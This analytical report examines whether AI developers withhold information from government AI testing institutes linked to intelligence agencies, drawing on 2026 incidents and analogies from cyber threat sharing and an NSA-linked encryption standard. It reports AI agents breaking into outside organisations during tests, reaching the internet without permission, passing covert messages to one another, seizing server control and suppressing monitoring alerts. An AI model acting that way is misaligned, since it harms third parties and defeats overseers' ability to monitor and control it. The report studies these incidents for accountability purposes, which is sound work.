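TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes outside commentators who explained the exclusion in different ways, but none of them mentioned GCHQ. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and called the exclusion "just the start of what is to come". The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought the episode showed the weakness of any institute that depends on companies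 volunteering their models.

ENISA's experience also counts against the idea that developers mainly avoid testers with intelligence connections. ENISA is the EU's cyber security agency, and the EU has no intelligence service comparable to GCHQ. Yet ENISA began testing a Mythos model only five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. It got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. AISI had tested both companies' models earlier. The comparison is rough, because AISI had an established relationship with Anthropic and the EU has legal powers over AI companies that Britain lacks. A developer may worry more about a regulator than about a spy agency, or may give models first to the testers it knows.

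A problem at AISI is a more plausible rival explanation. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only at the end of September, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations of its own, and could have decided that early September was a bad time to give AISI a powerful hacking model with relaxed safeguards. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same period, so the pause can't have prevented all testing. This explanation does not involve fear of GCHQ either.

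Anthropic may have had private reservations about AISI and welcomed a request that spared it from explaining them. It could make its statement about widening access without giving anything up. But there is no direct evidence of such a motive, and the company had disclosed a great deal to AISI when nobody was asking it to hold back, which is better evidence of its attitude than speculation.

American security officials reduced what AISI could learn by asking companies to withhold models. Britain loses the same access whether a developer withholds a model because it fears AISI's intelligence ties or because US officials asked it to, but the remedy is different. Stricter promises about what AISI shares with GCHQ would have done nothing to satisfy the Office of the National Cyber Director, whereas lobbying Washington apparently worked. The office may conceivably have worried about British intelligence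 seeing an American model's capabilities first, but even then the reluctance would have been the US government's, not Anthropic's.

### What companies' choices suggest about their preferences

Companies seldom say publicly whom they trust, but the arrangements they lobby for and the agencies they approach voluntarily offer some indirect evidence.

OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week President Trump signed his executive order, when security officials were gaining influence over the centre. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies, Hindustan Times reported. A White House national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

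One reason to prefer CAISI was that it could publish its findings. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and researchers if security agencies had more control. A developer that does well in a government test can show a published result to customers and critics. A classified result is much less useful to the developer, and a bad one can still delay the launch. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want a civilian tester even if it did not fear intelligence agencies.

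OpenAI also kept talking to the officials whose influence was growing. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the export order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

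OpenAI seems to have objected more to how officials controlled the release than to their knowing about the model. That fits its 2025 proposal for a single "front door" to the government with national security experts behind it. But a company can prefer one arrangement and still comply fully with another, so OpenAI's lobbying does not show that it would have told CAISI anything it kept from Cairncross or the NSA.

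Anthropic's work on nuclear safeguards is an example of a developer disclosing information to a government agency because the agency has classified expertise. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its specialists know which technical questions could help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret, so a company cannot thoroughly test its models on the subject by itself. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in 2024 to assess its models. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that it had an accuracy of about 96% in preliminary tests.

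The arrangement let each side protect its secrets. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic developed and tested the classifier on invented conversations so that it didn't have to give the agency its customers' chats. The economic models predict disclosure when the developer can benefit only by disclosing, as it did here. NNSA couldn't help Anthropic judge the danger of its models' answers without examining what the models could produce.

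Anthropic has less reason to hold back from NNSA on nuclear weapons than from the NSA on cyber security. NNSA does not decide when Anthropic may release a model, and it has good reason to want nuclear safeguards to work. The NSA has a say over covered models and may have a use for an unfixed software flaw. Anthropic also loses little commercially by discussing nuclear weapons, which it doesn't want to help customers build, whereas it sells skill at finding software flaws. Its cooperation with NNSA is good evidence that secrecy and security staff alone don't put developers off, but much weaker evidence of how developers would behave towards the NSA.

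### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI agreed to let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, but it is unclear from that agreement whether the company also shared its worst internal results or its own agents' logs. At the end of November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also asked AI companies to be transparent. He may have done this partly for political effect, but it suggests that the government did not assume AISI already knew everything the companies knew.

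Refusals rarely become public. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models under test. According to Westminster Brief, another minister said in May that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, but a company can "engage" without handing over a model. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper. Even Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet AISI.

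A model may go untested even if its developer did not refuse access. AISI chooses which models to examine, and its security problems limited what it could run in September. Gaps in its publications could reflect a shortage of staff, a confidentiality agreement or a developer's reluctance, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

The effect of intelligence ties is also hard to isolate because much else changed over the same three years. Models became far better at hacking, the institutes became more skilled, and the US government went from encouraging British tests to asking companies to delay them, then to encouraging them again. Without AISI's connection to GCHQ, a developer might have shared even more, or it might have shared less because the institute would have lacked cyber specialists and secure facilities. Neither country had a comparable institute without such ties.

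Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of candour. No known survey has asked developers' staff whether they have withheld something from AISI or CAISI because of who else might see it. Nor has anyone published a comparison of what a developer knew about a model before launch with what it told an institute. That would require the company's internal records.

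## What developers told governments after incidents in 2026

Incidents can be better evidence of candour than access to models, because investigators can later establish when a developer learned of a problem and when it told anyone. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers during training and tests. A developer has more reason to delay such news than any other, because it damages its reputation and may lead to lawsuits. If developers also fear intelligence agencies, they can be expected to be slowest to tell the parts of government connected with those agencies.

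This evidence is limited because an intrusion has a victim, who may discover it independently. Intrusions are therefore harder to hide than bad test results, and a developer that reports intrusions promptly may still keep quiet about problems that nobody else could find.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, both with reduced safeguards. Agents running on these models reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had notified law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

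OpenAI published its own timeline in a technical report on 26 August. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity on internal systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

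OpenAI therefore had only about a day to tell a government before it told everyone. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed person who said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had spoken to law enforcement and "other government authorities", but the article gives no dates and names no agencies. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports that a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, but did not say when.

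It is not publicly known whether CAISI, AISI, the NSA or GCHQ heard about the incident before 21 July. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two private research organisations and the affected companies, but no government body. CAISI could have heard through Kratsios, who, according to one official, was already helping to manage the incident.

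It is also debatable when OpenAI "knew". Its report describes several earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were using an internal software server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
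- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that server. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

OpenAI reported the flaw in the server software to the software's maker on 6 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Hearing about these signs in June would have helped a government institute more than a briefing after the break-in, but it is unclear whether OpenAI mentioned them to one. If the company's leaders had not understood the problem, they could hardly have explained it to CAISI.

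The institutes' access arrangements may also have missed the model that did most of the damage. They mostly cover models that a developer is about to release, and this one was for internal research only. A developer could give CAISI early access to every product and still have no occasion to show it an internal research model.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. The Australian government believes the agent did not see personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing old training runs, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to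 parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August.

On 10 September, almost a month later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for the public to report security flaws. The email referred to a "security vulnerability", but it said that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and read internal files, and it offered a briefing. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

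In this case, a government AI institute learned of the incident before the public did, but apparently from other officials. OpenAI had contacted the agency whose website was faulty, rather than the institute that studies dangerous AI.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced the breach by 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's Sam Altman. The government was partly responsible for the two-week delay in telling the public. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

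Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting was an earlier opportunity to tell Marles about the breach, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When members asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now warn affected parties even if it had only partial information. The week before, it had alerted New South Wales to another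 intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

More intrusions came to light that autumn. OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified dozens of organisations about its models' behaviour, and by the hearing the number had passed 100. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the affected bodies included the US Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. It is unclear when OpenAI told the department or whether anyone there told CAISI.

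### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The dates are less clear for the other developers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It had searched its records after the Hugging Face attack. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a breach of an Australian government website. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that an incident had occurred during a test in May. Meta had a case in August, but it is unclear when the company learned of it or which officials it told.

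| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from May | By 23 July at the latest | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
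| Google, internal test | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit a similar problem, or prompted it to look for one. About four months passed between Google's test and its confirmation. Unless Google told CAISI or another agency privately in May, this appears to be the clearest example of a company waiting for journalists to force a disclosure. If it did tell an agency, it was candid with the government and silent only in public.

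### What OpenAI showed METR

OpenAI gave the fullest known account of the Hugging Face attack to private researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days there. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice and provided a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps.

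They received more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had sent to one another. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning.

OpenAI also set limits on METR's investigation. It chose the period to be investigated, and the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response to the incident were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than 100. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

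There is no public sign that any institute received as much. AISI or CAISI may have seen the same records confidentially, but neither has said so. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that would let METR and three other private organisations examine its internal models and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. That report doesn't mention a government institute either.

OpenAI had reasons to choose private researchers at METR besides any distrust of officials with intelligence ties. METR could publish its findings quickly and give OpenAI's account some independent support, whereas the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing. AISI was dealing with the incident in its own cyber tests that August. METR also had no power to delay a launch or bring a case, and it agreed to let OpenAI remove material. A government institute might have been unable to accept those terms, even if it had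 no connection to a spy agency.

METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A government institute that relies on voluntary disclosure has the same incentive to be gentle with developers, and would still have it after cutting its links with intelligence agencies.

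### Why the news came late

Most of the delay that outsiders can measure came from slow detection. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the Medicare breach, but it noticed nothing for the first 54. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible nine days after the first intrusion and told the public a day later.

Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and they decide how hard to look. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Around the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for earlier incidents. There is no evidence that OpenAI had earlier chosen to save money and not know, and its missed alerts look more like confusion, but a developer might make that choice.

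The 30 days between discovery and the Medicare email need a different explanation. Kwon's is believable, since a security team would want to know what an agent had taken before it wrote to a foreign government. But a short warning would not have prevented further investigation, and the speed of the New South Wales notice suggests that OpenAI could have sent one. (The comparison flatters the later notice somewhat, because real-time monitoring had caught that intrusion and left staff less to reconstruct.)

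The law also set no deadline. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies alone decided whether to disclose such incidents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and would support a reporting law. The lack of a reporting duty made delay possible, though it doesn't explain why a company would want to wait. It probably does explain why the email went to such an obscure address, since nobody had told OpenAI whom to contact.

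#### Reputational damage

Embarrassment is a plausible explanation, and the two OpenAI cases fit it fairly well. In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face was already investigating, had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, and had gone to the police. OpenAI was unlikely to stay anonymous for long, and it came forward within a day. In the Medicare case, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which the company took a month to send. Economic models of self-reporting predict this pattern, in which firms come forward sooner when they expect someone to find out anyway.

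Two cases can't establish the pattern, however, and these two differed in urgency. Hugging Face was repairing damage from an attack on its production systems and needed to know immediately which credentials the agents held. The Medicare intrusion was already two months old when OpenAI found it.

OpenAI's email is also evidence against concealment. A company that cared only about its reputation would not have sent it if it thought nobody would find the breach. On 16 September, before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

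The delay probably harmed OpenAI's reputation more than the breach did. Albanese later described the hack as minor, but in September he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government formally called the disclosure inadequate. Other developers might learn from this to report sooner, but they might also notice that OpenAI received this criticism over a breach it could have kept secret.

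#### Lawsuits and the FTC

The risk of being sued gives a developer a firmer reason to say little, as California showed on November 16, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes to how the company works and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

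Much of California's material against OpenAI came from the company itself. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and Bonta cited the number when he announced the case. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's published admission that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A lawyer at a rival developer could reasonably conclude that if the company reports frankly to one part of government, another part may use the report as evidence.

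The complaint reportedly says that OpenAI had made only 27 of those 80 incidents public, a figure that SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* takes from NBC News. If it is right, OpenAI had publicised about a third of the incidents that it admitted to state investigators, who had served it with a subpoena in October. No other figure from the 2026 incidents comes as close to measuring withheld bad news, but this one covers only what OpenAI withheld from the public. Nobody has said how many of the incidents OpenAI reported to CAISI or AISI. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI says it generally withholds details that would identify the organisations affected.

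The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the industry. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the inquiry covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it could have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious in August if they knew about it, which is unclear. The lawyers were involved by then, since OpenAI's report mentions outside experts "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigation's findings legally privileged.

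Developers may worry that CAISI will pass their information to other agencies. That worry is much the same whether they fear the FTC or the NSA, and fearing that a law enforcement agency will receive the information is at least as plausible as fearing that an intelligence agency will.

#### Security agencies

The little that is known suggests that fear of security agencies did not cause the delays, since such fear should have led OpenAI to tell those agencies later than it told others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had been open with law enforcement, and a White House adviser was briefed within three days of the company identifying its own agents. In Australia, the long delay was in telling a social services agency about the agency's website. Neither of Kwon's explanations involved intelligence services, though he would have had little reason to raise them at a public hearing.

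Security researchers who find a flaw normally write to the operator of the faulty system, and OpenAI had done the same with the maker of its server software in July. It must also have expected the agency to pass on news that an AI model had broken into a government website. Its choice of a public mailbox therefore does not by itself show that it was avoiding Australia's security officials, who would have asked harder questions.

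The incidents provide the least information about AISI and CAISI. OpenAI may have called both institutes on 20 July, or both may have learned of the incident only from the announcement. Without knowing when the institutes were told, outsiders cannot compare how quickly developers tell institutes with intelligence ties with how quickly they tell everyone else.

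## Evidence from cyber security, encryption standards and aviation

Other fields have relied on voluntary reports for decades. In some, the body that collects the reports works closely with an agency that people have reason to fear. In aviation, the US government moved the collection of reports to a separate body because of that fear. These fields differ from AI testing in important ways, but they have years of figures and official inquiries, which AI testing lacks.

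### American companies and cyber threat data

A company under attack can often see technical traces that would help others defend themselves, such as the address an attack came from or the text of a fraudulent email. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages, but does not require, American companies to share these "cyber threat indicators" with the government and with each other.

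Companies send indicators to the Department of Homeland Security mostly through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the department's cyber security agency, CISA, has run since 2016. Under the Act, the service must automatically pass everything it receives to the office of the Director of National Intelligence and six government departments, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. Nobody may delay or alter the information unless the heads of all seven agree. The NSA also receives it, as part of the Defense Department. A company that uses the service therefore can't send indicators to CISA, a civilian agency, without also sending them to the intelligence agencies.

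Congress did keep the NSA from collecting the reports itself. The president may choose a second agency to receive indicators, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. Companies also get several protections:

- Agencies may use the indicators only for listed purposes, mainly cyber security, preventing specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes such as fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.
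- Regulators may not use them to take action against a company's lawful activities, although the indicators can inform new rules on cyber security.
- Officials must withhold them from anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request, with no discretion to do otherwise.
- Sharing a trade secret or a legally privileged document doesn't end its protection.
- CISA removes the company's name before passing an indicator on, unless the company agrees to be identified.

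The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over what they share. According to guidance from CISA (2024), a company normally has to share through the Homeland Security channel to get this protection. If it gives the same indicator directly to another agency, such as the NSA, it keeps the Act's other protections but loses this one, even if that agency immediately forwards the indicator to Homeland Security.

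The list of permitted uses does not include general intelligence gathering, though some of the listed purposes could cover intelligence work, such as identifying who was behind an attack. The list is still a much firmer limit than British law places on GCHQ, which may use information it obtains for one of its functions to carry out any of the others.

#### Who took part

The Homeland Security inspector general has tracked participation since the service began, and the figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

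| Year | Federal agencies | Companies and other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

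The relay to the NSA is a poor explanation for the fall after 2020. Congress had required the relay from the start, yet the number of companies and other outside participants more than tripled in the first four years. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of federal agencies taking part fell by 60%, compared with 49% for everyone else. Federal agencies have much less reason than companies to fear the NSA, so something probably went wrong with the service itself.

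In a 2024 report, the inspector general blamed the fall mainly on poor outreach. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the service without explaining why. The inspectors tried but failed to interview CISA's senior leaders about that decision. One major participant had learned of the service only through its own research. But the pause in promotion can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest fall came the year before.

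The number of indicators shared is a worse measure of candour than the number of participants. Indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency, which the inspector general did not name, stopped contributing. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system. The total rose almost tenfold in 2024, mainly because one cyber security platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Neither change is good evidence of how willing ordinary companies were to share.

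#### Why companies hold back

There is little good survey evidence on companies' reasons. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. They found the service useful, but they did not include anyone who had left in frustration or distrust.

The best available account of companies' reluctance comes from government officials. In the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Justice Department reported that some companies believe cooperating with law enforcement may have bad business and regulatory consequences. Some also thought that sharing could disrupt their operations, help competitors or raise antitrust problems. The Energy Department said companies were tired of receiving so many indicators. No agency listed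 fear of the NSA, or fear that shared information would be used for intelligence.

This is second-hand evidence, and a company that distrusted intelligence agencies might not say so to the Justice Department. The report also came from the intelligence agencies' own watchdog. But companies were apparently willing to tell officials that they feared regulators and prosecutors, which is also unflattering to the government.

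Their fear of prosecutors seems to go beyond what has happened under the Act. Senior prosecutors who review computer-intrusion cases could not recall anyone using information shared under the Act as evidence in a criminal trial, although the Justice Department doesn't keep count. By the end of the period the report covers, the Act had also restricted regulators' use of indicators for nine years, but a written limit evidently did not reassure everyone. Some of the companies may have been thinking of the FBI's ordinary investigations, which the Act's limits don't cover.

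Companies also seem to have got less from the intelligence agencies than one might expect. The Treasury complained that cyber threat information from other agencies was usually classified, which made it much less useful, and that declassified versions often lacked context. In 2024, CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with companies after deciding that the sharing wasn't worth the cost of technology and staff. In the economic models of disclosure, the intelligence a company gets in return can compensate it for the risks of sharing, but only if the company can use it.

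#### When the protections lapsed

Congress set the Act to last ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute. Companies went without its protections for six weeks, until President Trump approved an extension to 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act lapsed again for a few days before he signed a second extension on 3 February. This extended the Act to the end of September 2026 and restored the protections retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

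The law's lapse in autumn 2025 tested how much its protections mattered. If companies shared information only because the law shielded them, sharing should have dropped sharply in October. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the effect on sharing appears to have been limited, but gives no figures. Companies also had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law, so a permanent repeal might have a larger effect.

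Business groups wanted the protections back. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes several associations warning that a lapse would threaten Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities in the age of AI. Congress extended the Act again in September 2026, to 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns. By November, 35 business associations were urging Congress to keep a provision in the House defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Congress's audit office, GAO, had concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the Act helped sharing, mainly because it led agencies to build the tools for it.

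Lobbying is weak evidence of what companies would do without the law, since legal protection has no downside for them, but it does indicate which risks they want covered. In their letter, the associations emphasised "legal certainty". They asked Congress to keep the arrangement, including the automatic relay to the NSA, which had been in force alongside the provisions they valued for more than ten years.

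Cyber threat indicators are much less sensitive than most of what an AI developer could show CAISI. They usually describe an outsider's attack, so a company can share one without admitting that its own product is dangerous. The Act also covers only narrow information. Under CISA's guidance, the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside the Act, as would network logs shared in bulk. A method of bypassing an AI model's safeguards might qualify, because the Act covers ways of defeating security controls, but an AI agent's complete logs or a worrying test result from training probably would not.

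### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which receives voluntary reports of cyber attacks, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. When a company suffers a serious attack, the centre's staff give it free, confidential help to work out what happened and limit the damage. If companies generally avoided intelligence agencies, the NCSC should find it especially hard to get them to contact it.

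The worry that lawyers hear from their clients is about the data protection regulator rather than the NCSC itself. Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU* describes companies that are happy to discuss whether to inform customers or regulators, but less sure about calling the NCSC. Some ask, "if we tell the NCSC, will it tell the ICO?" The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to protect personal data.

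The NCSC had already promised at its annual conference not to pass confidential information about attacks to the Information Commissioner without the victim's consent, the law firm Hunton reported. On 12 September 2023 the heads of the two bodies included the promise in a memorandum of understanding; Inside Privacy quotes the clause. According to The Record, the NCSC noted that sharing a victim's information without consent would be illegal under the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

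By law, GCHQ may disclose information only for certain purposes, and helping another body collect fines isn't normally one of them. A company that reports an attack to GCHQ, an intelligence agency, can therefore be more confident that the regulator won't hear of it than if it told many other public bodies.

Information can pass more freely from the ICO to the NCSC than the other way. Edgar reports that the ICO agreed to give the NCSC anonymised and combined data on incidents, and details of specific incidents "where the matter is of national significance". GCHQ may therefore learn of a serious breach that a company reports to the ICO. The two bodies apparently expected companies to be more upset by disclosure to the regulator than by disclosure to the intelligence agency.

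To reward companies for seeking help, the ICO also agreed in the memorandum to explore how it could show that "meaningful engagement" with the NCSC would reduce a penalty, but it set no fixed reduction that a company could count on. The National Crime Agency has since signed a nearly identical agreement with the ICO, including the rule on consent, according to Slaughter and May.

#### How much goes unreported

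The NCSC's annual review for 2024 counted 1,957 reports, of which 430 needed support from its incident team. It is hard to tell how many incidents go unreported. The government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* found that half of British businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, which would mean hundreds of thousands of businesses. But most of these incidents were fraudulent emails, which hardly call for a national agency's help, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure reluctance to report.

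Officials think too many serious attacks go unreported. In a joint blog post in May 2023, the NCSC and the ICO wrote that they were increasingly worried about the attacks they never hear about, especially ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In January 2025, the Home Office proposed making ransomware reports compulsory, partly because it couldn't measure the problem from voluntary ones.

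Under-reporting alone doesn't show that the NCSC's link to GCHQ deters victims. They may stay silent because they are embarrassed, want to pay a ransom quietly, or see no benefit in reporting. Isolating the effect of the link would require comparing the NCSC with a similar body that had no intelligence ties, and Britain has never run one alongside it.

A victim of a cyber attack also needs help immediately, whereas an AI developer with an awkward test result can usually wait. Unlike the victim, who is reporting a crime, the developer would be reporting a fault in its own product. The NCSC's promise mainly concerns the regulator and does not limit what the rest of GCHQ may do with a newly discovered weakness, which would matter most to a developer afraid of intelligence use.

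In one respect, though, the NCSC is a better comparison for AISI than any American case, because GCHQ, which it is part of, can't fine a company that reports an attack or stop an AI company releasing a model. Companies have brought problems to the NCSC on those terms since it opened in 2016.

### An encryption standard and the NSA

NIST, which houses CAISI, has lost trust before because of its ties to the NSA. It writes the encryption standards that US civilian agencies must follow and that much of the world's industry uses. It relies on outside cryptographers to point out weaknesses in its drafts.

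Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, was slow and mathematically unusual, and the NSA had championed it.

#### How the weakness works

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. Calculating *sP* from *s* is easy, but finding *s* from *sP* is practically impossible if the numbers are large enough.

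The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it calculates *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random number. It then calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret.

Suppose the person who chose the points also knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This person can take one output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out. One of them gives the point *sQ*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *sP*, which reveals the next secret and lets them predict every later number. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. Nobody without *d* can do it, because finding *d* from *P* and *Q* is as hard as the problem that keeps the secret safe.

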